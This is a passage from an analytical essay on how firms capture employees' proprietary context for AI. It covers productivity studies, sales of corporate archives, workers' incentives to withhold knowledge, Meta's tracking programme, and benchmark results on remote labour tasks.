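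The data cover 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats. The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't. They adjusted for each agent's usual performance and experience. Access raised problems solved per hour by about 15 percent, or 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the result, but a randomized pilot of about 50 workers showed similar effects.

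The least skilled fifth of agents gained the most, solving 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents should have gained too if the assistant had only made typing faster.

Two further results suggest that the best agents' habits spread to others. The wording of low-skilled and high-skilled agents' chats became more similar, rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. During outages of the assistant, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had often ignored them did not. Outages were rare, so the estimate of the speed improvement is uncertain, and the change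 in wording could partly reflect a change in what customers asked about.

A randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had similar results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of its support staff an assistant trained on the company's service chats and order details. On average, staff with access worked faster and got better ratings from customers, and weaker performers improved the most. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversation more than the solution.

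The best agents' work got worse at both companies. At Alibaba, the top fifth received lower ratings, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent longer away from the chat they were handling when they used the assistant, perhaps because it disrupted how they handled several customers at once. At the American firm, top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions even though their own work got slightly worse. This could harm later versions of the tool, because those agents supply its best training examples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline in the tool during their study, but they suggest that firms may need to pay people for what they contribute to training.

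GPT-3 is primitive by the standards of late 2026, so the 15 percent figure is weak evidence of what such a tool could do now. But the method of learning from outcomes is still a good guide to where companies can successfully record context.

### Why customer support was an easy case

Half of the support agents' chats were about payroll and taxes or account access, and 16 topics made up more than 90 percent. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by about 14 percent, compared with 10 percent for the most routine problems. An individual agent might rarely have seen these problems, but the firm had enough examples of them to train a model.

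The agent and customer communicated only by text, so the model had the same words as the agent, and the transcript contained almost everything relevant. The firm knew soon afterwards whether the agent had solved the problem, and its product was fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, a tool trained on old conversations may promote outdated practices.

The way the firm assigned customers matters even more for the argument about proprietary context. Each customer went to whichever agent was free, so agents had little chance to build up years of knowledge about a particular client. The assistant spread both general skills, such as asking questions before proposing a solution, and knowledge of the firm's product. A good agent from a competitor would already have had the general skills but would have had to learn the product.

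Account renewals are poorly suited to training an AI system. There are few of them, and they often depend on conversations by phone or over lunch that leave no transcript. It can take years to learn whether a concession was wise, and even then the client may have stayed for another reason. A firm that wanted to automate renewals would have to rely more on memory, connectors and the account executive's help than on further training.

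### Proposals that still need a test

Most of the broader systems that researchers proposed in 2026 have much less evidence to support them. Bakal's format is one of the better tested because Yahoo's engineers use it, but the evidence is a survey of what those engineers thought they gained. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* describes a system that would connect a firm's documents, conversations, rules and software. A Brazilian hospital has put three of the system's six planned stages into operation. The paper presents this as early evidence and leaves proper validation to later work.

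Sundaresan built a working prototype of Hivemind but did not measure whether it helps a company. The paper's survey of related work includes a shared memory for coding agents that some teams at one company already use, though nobody has evaluated its usefulness yet. It also includes a scheme for routing questions between organizations, which has no prototype. Another system, MELD, merges the memories of several agents and has experimental results.

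None of these proposals includes an estimate of the annual cost of keeping a firm's records accurate, which matters most for whether a proposal would pay off. A demonstration can start with fresh notes, but after five years a company will have notes by former employees about products it no longer sells.

### The market for company records and expertise

AI developers also buy records that contain context, some of them from firms that are closing down. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, began offering their code, documents, emails and Slack messages to AI developers in 2026. It had handled nearly 100 such deals over the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. The captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of records, its former chief executive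 told Forbes in a report that beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* excerpts.

The largest known sale of company records involves Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reported in August that Google had won the auction. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the sale included 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages and 176,000 employee records. Even if the full $10 million is attributed to the emails and Teams messages, Google paid less than two cents for each.

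Brokers have also offered companies that are still in business one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal documents, emails, messages and support tickets, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). One of the sellers, OOAK, says its annualized revenue has passed $100 million, as Business Quarter reports in *OOAK commercialises corporate data for AI* (2026). The brokers have an interest in making the market look large.

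Buyers use much of this material to build simulated workplaces in which agents practise office tasks. Real archives are useful for this because they are messy. People change their minds, answer in the wrong thread and refer to meetings that nobody recorded. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that variety and depth can matter more than volume, so a rich Slack archive from one company may sell for more than all the messages, emails and calendars of another. But no company has published a test that compares training on real records with the alternatives, so the prices reflect only what buyers expect to gain from the data.

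An archive from a defunct airline contains little current context. It may show who had to approve a refund at Spirit, but nobody needs to know that any more. An agent could still learn from it how approvals usually work, where people tend to put the reasons for a decision, and when a later message overrides a document. These general skills would make it easier for the agent to find context at the next company that uses it. The trade in such archives therefore threatens context holders mostly by making context easier to find. A sale by a company that is still operating could do more direct damage, because the archive may include prices, plans and clients that matter to its rivals today.

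AI developers also buy individuals' expertise through data companies, which hire scientists, lawyers, doctors and academics by the hour to produce examples of complex work. Robert Wolfe of Rutgers and Aayushi Dangol studied how five of these companies and their chief executives describe the business in posts on X and 29 podcasts from the second half of 2025. They conclude that the future these companies describe for experts looks precarious, much like other gig work. They didn't test how well models learn from the experts. A lawyer who writes a sample answer about a liability clause is selling professional knowledge, but would probably break a duty of confidentiality by including a real client's negotiating position.

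### Paying for AI with know-how

A firm that never sells its records might still give away know-how by using an outside model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calls this the "reverse information paradox". The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a seller of information may have to give it away to prove its worth. Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer gives away information instead. In ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model without giving up*, he says that models learn from prompts, agents' use of tools and "especially the corrections people make when the model is wrong".

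Corrections are a good source of context. If an executive tells an agent never to offer a certain client quarterly billing, the instruction records a fact that might otherwise have stayed in the executive's head. Whether that fact reaches anyone outside the company depends mainly on the company's contract with the AI developer. The leading developers' standard business terms have generally barred them from training on customers' data without permission, and ITPro's account includes no case in which a rival obtained a company's know-how through a model. But a company has to trust its supplier to follow those terms, and it may have agreed to weaker ones for some of the tools its staff use.

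Nadella advises companies to keep their own tests, feedback and records of agents' work, and to make sure they can switch models. According to Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, he made a similar case at Davos for what he called "firm sovereignty", a company's ability to put its tacit knowledge into models it controls. The advice is sensible, but Microsoft sells the cloud services companies would run such models on, and The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* notes that Microsoft helped build the system he is warning about.

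### What the law keeps out

A company's files contain a lot of information that belongs to its clients and suppliers, and its contracts with them often limit who may see it and what the company may use it for. A clause that allows a supplier's prices to be used "for the purposes of this agreement" probably doesn't cover training a model that will negotiate with the supplier's competitors. Somebody has to read the contracts to find out what they allow, and when there are thousands of them, this can be a large part of the cost of giving AI systems the context.

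In the United States and the European Union, trade-secret law protects a company's information only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can meet this requirement while sharing files with an AI service under a strict confidentiality agreement, as it can with other suppliers. Selling the same files for general training is much riskier, because another customer might extract a secret from the trained model. The secret would also be difficult to remove, since the model doesn't store it in a single file that can be deleted.

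A client can usually keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, but may lose that privilege by sharing them with outsiders. A company that sells its email archive would therefore first have to find and remove its lawyers' advice, including any parts managers pasted into other messages.

Employees have claims on the records too. The flight attendants' union went to court over the Spirit sale, and 121 members of Congress criticized it. The judge approved it in November 2026 after Google accepted new terms (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, 2026). Google will not receive health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary and safety records or identity documents. The rest must be anonymized, with a review by an independent assessor, and Google has agreed not to try to re-identify anyone. Anonymizing the records leaves the general pattern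 of the work but removes many of the particulars. A model may learn that an operations manager often overruled the schedule without learning which manager it was or why colleagues trusted that person's judgement.

*Corporate Language Model (CLM)* goes further and argues that rules in healthcare, banking and the public sector prohibit sending primary operational data to outside models. That claim is too broad. American health-privacy law, for instance, lets a hospital use an outside processor if the two sign a suitable contract. Where the rules or the client do forbid it, a company can run a smaller model on its own machines, as the paper recommends. That keeps the data in-house, but the company still has duties to individual clients. A law firm, for example, can't let its own model use one client's confidential information to help another.

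## Will workers hand over what they know?

Employees know much of the context that companies have not yet recorded, and helping to record it may not be in their interest. Employers faced this problem long before AI. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto American factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to write down what workers knew about their jobs. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, who retells the story in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), calls this a power grab. Once managers had the knowledge, they told each worker how to do the job and how long it should take. Workers began to strike in places that adopted Taylor's methods.

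O'Connor argues that white-collar experts have more leverage, because a stopwatch can't capture their judgement and companies need their active help. For example, the investment firm Bridgewater wanted a language model to pick out relevant information from news stories and financial documents. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. After Bridgewater used its own experts and data to train a smaller model, accuracy rose to about 85 percent. This is one firm's result on one task, and newer models may need less help, but it gives some idea of how much experts can improve a model. According to Anthropic's company interviews, some experts had refused to cooperate.

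### What workers do when they learn about AI training

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, call the recorded part of a worker's labour "knowledge supply", because a company can use it to train AI. They ran an experiment to test whether workers supply less of it once they understand this. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarizes the experiment in their latest draft, from March 2026. It had 971 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys. Half, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of how people work, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched an equivalent video that left this out.

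The 2025 draft reprints part of its two scripts, which both describe AI handling customer service, expense reports and slides for clients. Viewers of one script hear that AI may be able to do some of their tasks, while viewers of the other hear that the data they produce every day can teach AI to do them. Since both groups hear that AI can do office work, general worry about AI is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

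The researchers then offered a $10 bonus for the survey data participants had already provided. Of those who had seen the video about training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Those who had seen the video were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay.

This is better evidence than an opinion poll because refusing cost participants money, and because taking surveys is work that AI may take over. But $10 is very little next to a salary, and survey answers are not much like ten years of knowledge about a client. People who have just watched a video about the issue are also more alert to it than they would be on an ordinary working day. The 2025 draft, which used a different sample, found a much weaker effect when participants only had to give permission for their answers to be used. Most people agreed, and the video lowered agreement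 by only about 3 percent. The effect of awareness may therefore depend a lot on how someone asks.

The 2026 participants also reported knowing much that their companies' manuals and internal wikis don't contain. They mentioned judgement, communication skills and an understanding of particular customers, projects and processes. Only that understanding is clearly proprietary context. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed named at least one way to limit what their employer records about their work. The most common were talking off the record and writing less detailed documentation. These are workers' own beliefs, and people may overestimate how much they know and how well they could hide it.

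In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to office work, giving 61 full-time professionals in sales, marketing, human resources and management a simulated task from their own field. The salespeople, for example, negotiated a renewal with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they were authorized to approve, and granting it could set a precedent for other accounts. A language model then turned each participant's decision, written reasoning and chats with simulated coworkers into a draft "skill", an instruction file for AI agents. Participants corrected the draft and decided whether the organization could reuse it.

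Song and colleagues told some participants that human professionals would reuse the material and others that AI systems would. Participants were less likely to agree to reuse by AI. Those sharing with people tended to write about helping others, while those sharing with AI wrote more about losing control and being easier to replace. Participants who did agree to AI reuse released their conversations less often than their decisions or reasoning, partly because conversations contained sensitive information and were easy to misread out of context. This matters because proprietary context, such as a finance chief's departure, tends to come up in conversations.

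Participants expected that credit and continued control would make them more willing to share with AI, although some preferred to stay anonymous. With only 61 people and an imaginary company, the experiment can't show how employees would respond to a real request from their manager. They might be more guarded because their jobs are at stake, or they might agree because refusing would look bad.

### Why hiding knowledge can pay

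Cullen and colleagues also built a model of why a sensible worker might withhold knowledge. It has one firm, several workers and two periods, which we can think of as this year and next year:

1. This year, the firm agrees a wage with each worker. The wage can't depend on how much know-how the worker reveals, because the firm doesn't know what there is to reveal.
2. Each worker decides how much know-how to contribute. Holding some back lowers this year's output and takes some effort, such as avoiding recorded channels.
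3. The firm trains an AI system on the records of this year's work.
4. Next year, the firm and each worker bargain again, because neither side could commit to next year's wage in advance. If the talks fail, the firm can fall back on the AI.

Next year's pay is then

pay = γ × (θ − α)

where θ is what the worker produces, α is what the AI would produce in the same job, and γ is the share of the gains from a deal that the worker can bargain for. If the AI is better than the worker, pay falls to zero.

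Suppose an account executive brings in $200,000 a year and bargains as an equal, so γ is one half. Without AI, the firm gets nothing from the job if the talks fail, so they split the $200,000 evenly. Now suppose an AI trained on the executive's records could bring in $120,000 alone. A deal with the executive adds only $80,000 to that, so the executive's half is $40,000. The executive's pay has fallen from $100,000 to $40,000, even though the AI hasn't done any work. The firm still employs the executive, who is still better at the job, but it would now lose less if the executive left.

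An executive who sees this coming has a reason to withhold some knowledge. If holding back the story behind a few important deals cuts the AI's output to $70,000, the executive's pay next year is $65,000 instead of $40,000. With no discount for waiting a year, withholding is worthwhile if the executive values the effort it takes at less than $25,000.

Everyone can end up worse off when workers withhold what they know. In the extreme case, workers can freely hide everything, so this year they contribute nothing, the firm produces nothing and the AI learns nothing. Real jobs require workers to contribute something, but the loss from milder withholding can still exceed the AI's value. A firm may then do better by promising not to train AI on its employees' work, if they believe the promise.

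How much a worker gains by hiding knowledge also depends on what colleagues share. In the model, workers' records are substitutes, so each one adds less to the AI when the firm already has the others. If the rest of the sales team's records already give the AI most of what it needs, an executive gains little from the effort of holding back.

The model often overstates the threat to workers. It assumes that a worker who leaves earns nothing elsewhere, but if a rival would pay this executive $90,000, the firm can't offer $40,000. It also assumes that this year's records will be just as useful next year. When the client gets a new head of purchasing, much of what the AI learned about the old one becomes worthless, so handing over that knowledge would have cost the executive little.

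### Who should own the records?

The firm usually owns the records, which gives workers the reason described above to hide what they know. Cullen and colleagues compare this with two kinds of worker ownership. Under individual ownership, the firm needs each worker's agreement to use that worker's data. Under collective ownership, workers bargain together over wages and data, and the firm can't use anyone's data without a deal. Both arrangements remove the reason to hide knowledge, because sharing more no longer weakens a worker's position, but what workers earn from sharing can differ greatly between the two.

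Suppose a firm has two workers, and an AI trained on the records of either or both is worth 60 to the firm. If one worker refuses to sell, the firm can train on the other's records and still have an AI worth 60, so it has no reason to pay either of them. If they refuse together, the firm loses the full 60. With equal bargaining power, the pair and the firm would split that amount, and the pair would get 30.

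This result depends on how much the workers' records overlap. The first row of the table shows the case just described, and equal bargaining also applies in the other rows.

| Value of the AI to the firm | Firm's loss if one refuses | Individual ownership pays the pair | Collective ownership pays the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with either worker's records or both | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 45 with one worker's, 60 with both | 15 | 15 | 30 |
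| 30 with one worker's, 60 with both | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The support agents in *Generative AI at Work* were probably close to the first row, because thousands of them answered similar questions and any one agent's chats added little. Two account executives with different clients are closer to the last row, because neither can supply the other's client history. So individual ownership should work better for proprietary context than for common skills. If the AI were useless without both executives' records, each could block the project, and individual ownership would pay them even more. The model rules out this case.

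In the worst case, individual ownership of the data leaves workers worse off than if the AI had never existed. Cullen and colleagues prove this for three or more identical workers whose records are perfect substitutes, even if the workers have all the bargaining power. To return to the earlier figures, suppose three executives each bring in $200,000, and any one of their records is enough to train an AI that brings in $120,000 in each job. None of them can stop the AI by refusing, so each agrees, and next year each earns $40,000. If they own the data collectively, they can refuse together. The firm then has no AI, and each earns $100,000, as before. If the AI also raised total output, they would share the increase.

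Survey participants nevertheless preferred individual ownership, the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. They may value the right to refuse for themselves, which the model leaves out. Collective ownership has practical problems too. Members would have to agree how to divide the money when a top performer's records are worth much more than a beginner's, and an employer could argue that it supplied the computers, the clients and the trade secrets in those records.

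A union can also control only its own members' data. If it refuses to license general negotiating skills, an AI developer can hire lawyers and salespeople elsewhere to produce examples. Outsiders can't supply a particular client's history in the same way, so collective bargaining should be most effective for members' proprietary knowledge.

### Paying someone to train a replacement

Gans and Landry reach a more optimistic conclusion for the worker who trains the AI. They start from a standard theory that firms pay more than they have to so that workers have more to lose if they are caught slacking. An AI that is learning the job weakens the threat of being fired, because the job will end anyway. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a month more than the worker could get elsewhere. Losing it ten years early costs the worker up to $120,000, but losing it six months before an AI takes over costs only $6,000.

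A worker who slacks also teaches the AI nothing, so the job lasts until the firm notices. The firm therefore has to pay more for real effort than it would without AI. This leaves the worker who trains the system better off, even though the system will replace them. But if the AI learns quickly, the wage needed may be more than the firm is willing to pay, in which case the firm hires nobody and the AI never learns the job.

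Workers in this model can also obstruct the AI's training without lowering their output, for example by dealing with customers on channels that nobody records. This fits the survey better than Cullen and colleagues' assumption that withholding lowers output, since an executive can write less detailed notes and still close the same deals. Workers obstruct if training moves faster than the firm can detect obstruction. A firm that pays only a wage may therefore train its AI more slowly than the technology allows.

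A bonus paid when the system is complete could solve the problem. If it is at least as large as the premium the worker would have earned without AI, the firm can train at full speed, and the worker no longer gains or loses from the AI. But the worker has to trust the firm to pay, and the firm has an incentive to deny that this worker's help completed the system. That would be a problem with account renewals, because it is hard to say when an AI has finished learning about a client.

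Gans and Landry point out that both models could be right about the same job. They focus on the period when the system is learning, when the wage rises, while Cullen and colleagues focus on the period after it has learned, when the wage falls. No one has yet compared either model with data on what companies pay the people who train their systems.

### How much can a worker really hide?

Workers can most easily hide facts that are simple to state but that nobody has recorded. If an executive never mentions why a client rejected quarterly billing, the firm may not notice that anything is missing. Tacit skill is harder to withhold from a company that records the work. The support agents whose chats trained their firm's AI could have hidden how they calmed angry customers only by treating those customers worse.

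AI systems may also infer some facts from ordinary files. Five years of contracts and emails might show that the client turned down quarterly billing every time, in which case the executive would protect very little by staying silent. The model leaves this out because its AI is worth nothing if workers contribute nothing. In the earlier example, where the fully trained AI brings in $120,000, an executive who could hide everything at no cost would raise next year's pay from $40,000 to $100,000. But if the firm's existing files were enough for an AI that brings in $90,000, hiding everything else would raise that pay only to $55,000. The largest possible gain from hiding falls from $60,000 to $15,000.

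Withholding knowledge also has drawbacks that the model doesn't include. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that some workers now keep their expertise from colleagues because they fear their companies could use it to train AI. That makes it harder for new employees to learn the job, and someone who never explains anything may get little help in return.

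### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-known dispute over this kind of recording began in April 2026, when Meta started logging what its staff typed, how they moved the mouse and what appeared on their screens. Meta wanted the data from this programme, the Model Capability Initiative, for agents that use computers, arguing that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). It also told staff that the data was "not used for any other purpose". According to Gans and Landry, many employees still believed they were training their replacements. Meta was cutting about 10 percent of its workforce at the time.

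By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Gans and Landry put the total at over 1,600 and say the petition asked Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional. As a partial concession, Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC. HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) describes the opt-outs as limited and meant for staff who handled sensitive work. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request.

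The programme stopped later that month for a different reason. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported on June 22 that Meta was pausing it after sensitive data had become visible to the whole company. Fadilpašić's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (2026) reported the next day that nobody knew how long the pause would last. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended in mid-September, and Meta doesn't seem to have restarted it since.

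The case is weaker evidence of workers' leverage than the headlines suggest. Weeks of protest won half-hour pauses and the right to request exemptions, but recording stopped entirely only after the data leaked inside the company. The protest may still have made the programme harder to resume. The recordings were also a poor source of context about clients, because clicks and keystrokes seldom show why people do things. Employees could have kept the most valuable context out of the data by using the half-hour pauses for sensitive conversations.

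### Rules and agreements on work data

American employees have few legal rights to refuse to hand over what they know. Cullen and colleagues explain that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data generated through their work, so employers can largely set the terms in job contracts. State privacy laws often exclude data created at work. Copyright law's "work for hire" rule gives the employer ownership of whatever an employee writes as part of the job. Lawmakers designed that rule for finished products such as reports, long before anyone could profit from recording how an employee wrote them.

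Some unions have negotiated stronger protection. In 2023 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won contract terms that require studios to get consent and pay for digital replicas, and Cullen and colleagues cite its ban on using film recordings to train AI avatars without permission. An actor's face is unusually hard to replace as training data, because a studio that wants one star can't train on another. Most office workers don't have that advantage, except perhaps those who know a client nobody else knows.

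Other agreements do more to protect jobs and pay than to control training. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), an analysis of AI and human rights in the EU, lists several. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't require writers to use AI. NewsGuild agreements protect the work of union members and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism.

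European rules give workers more information about the systems that manage them. Spain's Riders Law entitles workers' representatives to learn the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions and employment. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers data processing, human oversight and consultation, but it applies to digital labour platforms such as delivery apps. Neither was written for cases where an employer wants to train an AI on an account executive's client emails, and neither sets a price for using them.

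Several academics have proposed going further. Ajunwa, in *AI and Captured Capital*, suggests treating workers' data as a capital stake, setting up a system for licensing it and creating a guaranteed income fund. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, make nine policy proposals, including intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Danielle Li, a co-author of *Labor as Capital*, has called for clearer rights over work data and payment for its use, according to MIT News. Much would depend on whether workers negotiated together. If each support agent could license only their own chats, the company could buy from whoever asked for the least, which a single licence negotiated for all of them would prevent.

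## Which tasks still depend on context that people hold?

A worker's knowledge gives them bargaining power only if the employer can't do the task without it. A practical way to find such tasks is to imagine giving one, along with a written brief and the files, to someone who has the right skills but has never worked at the firm. If that person would do the task well, it doesn't depend on context that only people hold. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly suggests showing instructions written for Claude to a colleague who knows little about the task, because if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too.

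It helps to run the test twice, once with the brief the firm would normally write and once with the best brief an insider could write in an hour. If the stranger fails with the ordinary brief but succeeds with the better one, an insider can write down the missing context within an hour, and the firm can then give it to an AI system. If the stranger fails both times, the context is probably tacit or doesn't exist yet. If the stranger could do the task but isn't allowed to see the files, the obstacle is permission.

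### Strangers in someone else's code

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR recorded how long the maintainers of one of its own code repositories took to resolve real issues, and gave some of the same issues to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's work still needed changes before METR could use it.

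Software maintainers can guess a bug's cause from past bugs, find it quickly because they know the code, and choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair because they know the organization's priorities. A stranger could learn the code from the files and the priorities from a one-sentence explanation, but the ability to guess causes from past bugs is harder to pass on.

However, the contractors' times cover only four issues, and some of the gap came from differences in ordinary expertise. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools or had to remind themselves how a statistical method worked, so outsiders who already knew these things would have been faster.

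People unfamiliar with a project also do better when its files are in good order. In *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues*, Borg, Tornhill and Mones (2023) studied 40 company codebases. In badly written code, developers who had written little of it needed 45 percent more time for small changes and 93 percent more for large ones. The researchers work at CodeScene, which sells tools for measuring code quality, and they observed ordinary work without assigning it at random. The result is still plausible, because clear code records some of what a newcomer would otherwise have to ask about.

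### Where the test misleads

Writing a brief for a stranger can be most of the work of a task. To brief a stranger on a contract renewal, an account executive has to decide how big a discount to offer and which of the client's complaints to take seriously, and after that there isn't much left to delegate. If a stranger can do the task from a brief, the firm could hand it over, but it saves money only if writing the brief costs less than doing the task.

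An AI system also differs from an outside contractor. It can read ten years of a client's emails overnight, which no contractor would do, and may infer things the brief leaves out. But it may fail at something any trained person could do, such as noticing that a drawing looks wrong.

Some of what people put in a brief is advice on how to work rather than context, and better models need less of it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions in its coding tool for its newest models and found no measurable loss on its coding tests. Those instructions were advice of this kind. They went to every customer, so they can't have contained any one firm's private facts.

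### An index of tacit knowledge

Nobody has run the stranger test across the whole economy. The nearest thing is an index by Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, which scores US occupations on how open their tasks are to automation. Schaal gave three language models about 19,000 task descriptions from the O*NET catalogue and asked them to score each task from 0 to 2 on four factors:

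- how much performance varies between workers with the same training (V), on the theory that people vary most at tasks evolution never prepared them for, which machines may find easier
- how many digital examples of the task exist (D)
- how little tacit knowledge it takes (T)
- how little advantage the human brain has, for instance in handling objects or reading emotions (B)

The score for a task is the plain average:

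exposure = (V + D + T + B) / 4

Schaal then averaged the models' scores and gave each occupation's core tasks double weight. A tacit score of 0 means that a task needs a lot of tacit knowledge, and higher scores mean that it needs less. Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet gets a 2. Inspecting a venue for an event gets a 0, because customers don't state everything they want and venue operators try to hide faults.

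Management, science and STEM occupations were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Tasks that needed a lot of tacit knowledge tended to look easy to automate on the other three factors, and they tended to be in better-paid occupations. With equal weights, a task that scores 2 on those three factors and 0 on tacit knowledge still averages 1.5 out of 2, so an occupation can rank as highly exposed even if most of its work takes years to learn.

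The link with pay is weaker evidence than it looks. Schaal told the models to treat a task as highly tacit if it required "extensive training, education, and seniority", and employers pay more for all three, whether or not the knowledge can be written down. The models also did all the scoring, no people checked these ratings, and one model rated only about 60 percent of the tasks.

O*NET describes each task in the same words for every employer, which is a more basic problem for the argument about context. The index can show that inspecting venues takes experience, but not whether that experience has to be at a particular firm. Newer indices have the same limitation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adds six facts about how people normally do each job, such as how often they talk face to face and how much accuracy matters, but none measures what a worker has to know about a particular employer.

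### What AI does with a full brief

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI directly on work where the stranger has everything needed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Half of those with a recorded time had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. The test works as follows:

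1. The freelancer who did the project supplies the brief, the input files and the finished work.
2. Reviewers check that nobody would need any other information to complete it, and ask the freelancer for whatever is missing.
3. An AI agent gets the brief and files, with an instruction not to ask questions.
4. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

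When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5 in July, but that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from a better set-up, which gives agents up to 24 hours per project and has another agent criticize their work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard doesn't yet include newer models such as Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

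Even with a full brief, the best agent tested failed on more than four in five projects. Missing context can't explain most of those failures. At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The newer failures are subtler. Fable 5 designed a much better engagement ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone still looked amateurish. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated image that didn't match its own crude 3D model.

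Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* nonetheless describes the RLI's briefs as underspecified, unlike the detailed task descriptions in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks. That may be partly right, because a brief can contain every fact and still not convey what the client would find attractive, which the freelancer may have picked up in conversation. Missing context could therefore explain some of the "poor quality", but not the 8-second videos.

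The RLI is a limited guide to office jobs because it omits both the office work that AI does best and the work that seems to depend most on context. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing because AI could already do much of it. They also left out customer service, recruiting, project management and any work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team. The remaining projects are largely design, video, audio and architecture.

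Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the RLI with two other tests in February 2026, when the top RLI score was 4 percent. On APEX-Agents, where tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law come with folders full of irrelevant files, the best model scored 30 percent. On GDPval, whose tasks are shorter than the RLI's, the best model matched or beat a professional 74 percent of the time. All three tests supply the facts that a task needs but leave out the company's wider policies and strategy. The scoring methods differ, but that alone cannot explain a range from 4 to 74 percent. Some kinds of work are much harder for models than others, so a low score on a task is not evidence that the task depends on context.

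### Ten tasks

The table applies the stranger test to five pairs of tasks. In each pair, the people who do the two tasks often have the same job title. The judgements about strangers and context are illustrative, and a firm with unusually good or bad records would get different answers. The best-known test of bug fixing is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5 had reached 95 percent on it by June 2026.

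| Task | Could a stranger do it? | Form of context | AI performance | What would make it automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a contract | Yes, with the firm's standard terms | Recorded, sometimes restricted | 30% on APEX-Agents in February, for law, banking and consulting together | A list of acceptable terms, and permission to use the files |
| Advising a long-standing client | Only partly | Unrecorded, tacit and not yet in existence | No score in these tests | Records of past meetings, and a client willing to talk to an AI |
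| Fixing a bug | Yes, but slowly | Mostly recorded | 95% on SWE-bench Verified | Good automatic tests and a note of the firm's priorities |
| Choosing a system's design | Could suggest options | Unrecorded reasons, undecided priorities | Recovered the structure of existing programs but rarely the ideas behind it, according to Shaw | A log of past decisions, and someone to settle the trade-offs |
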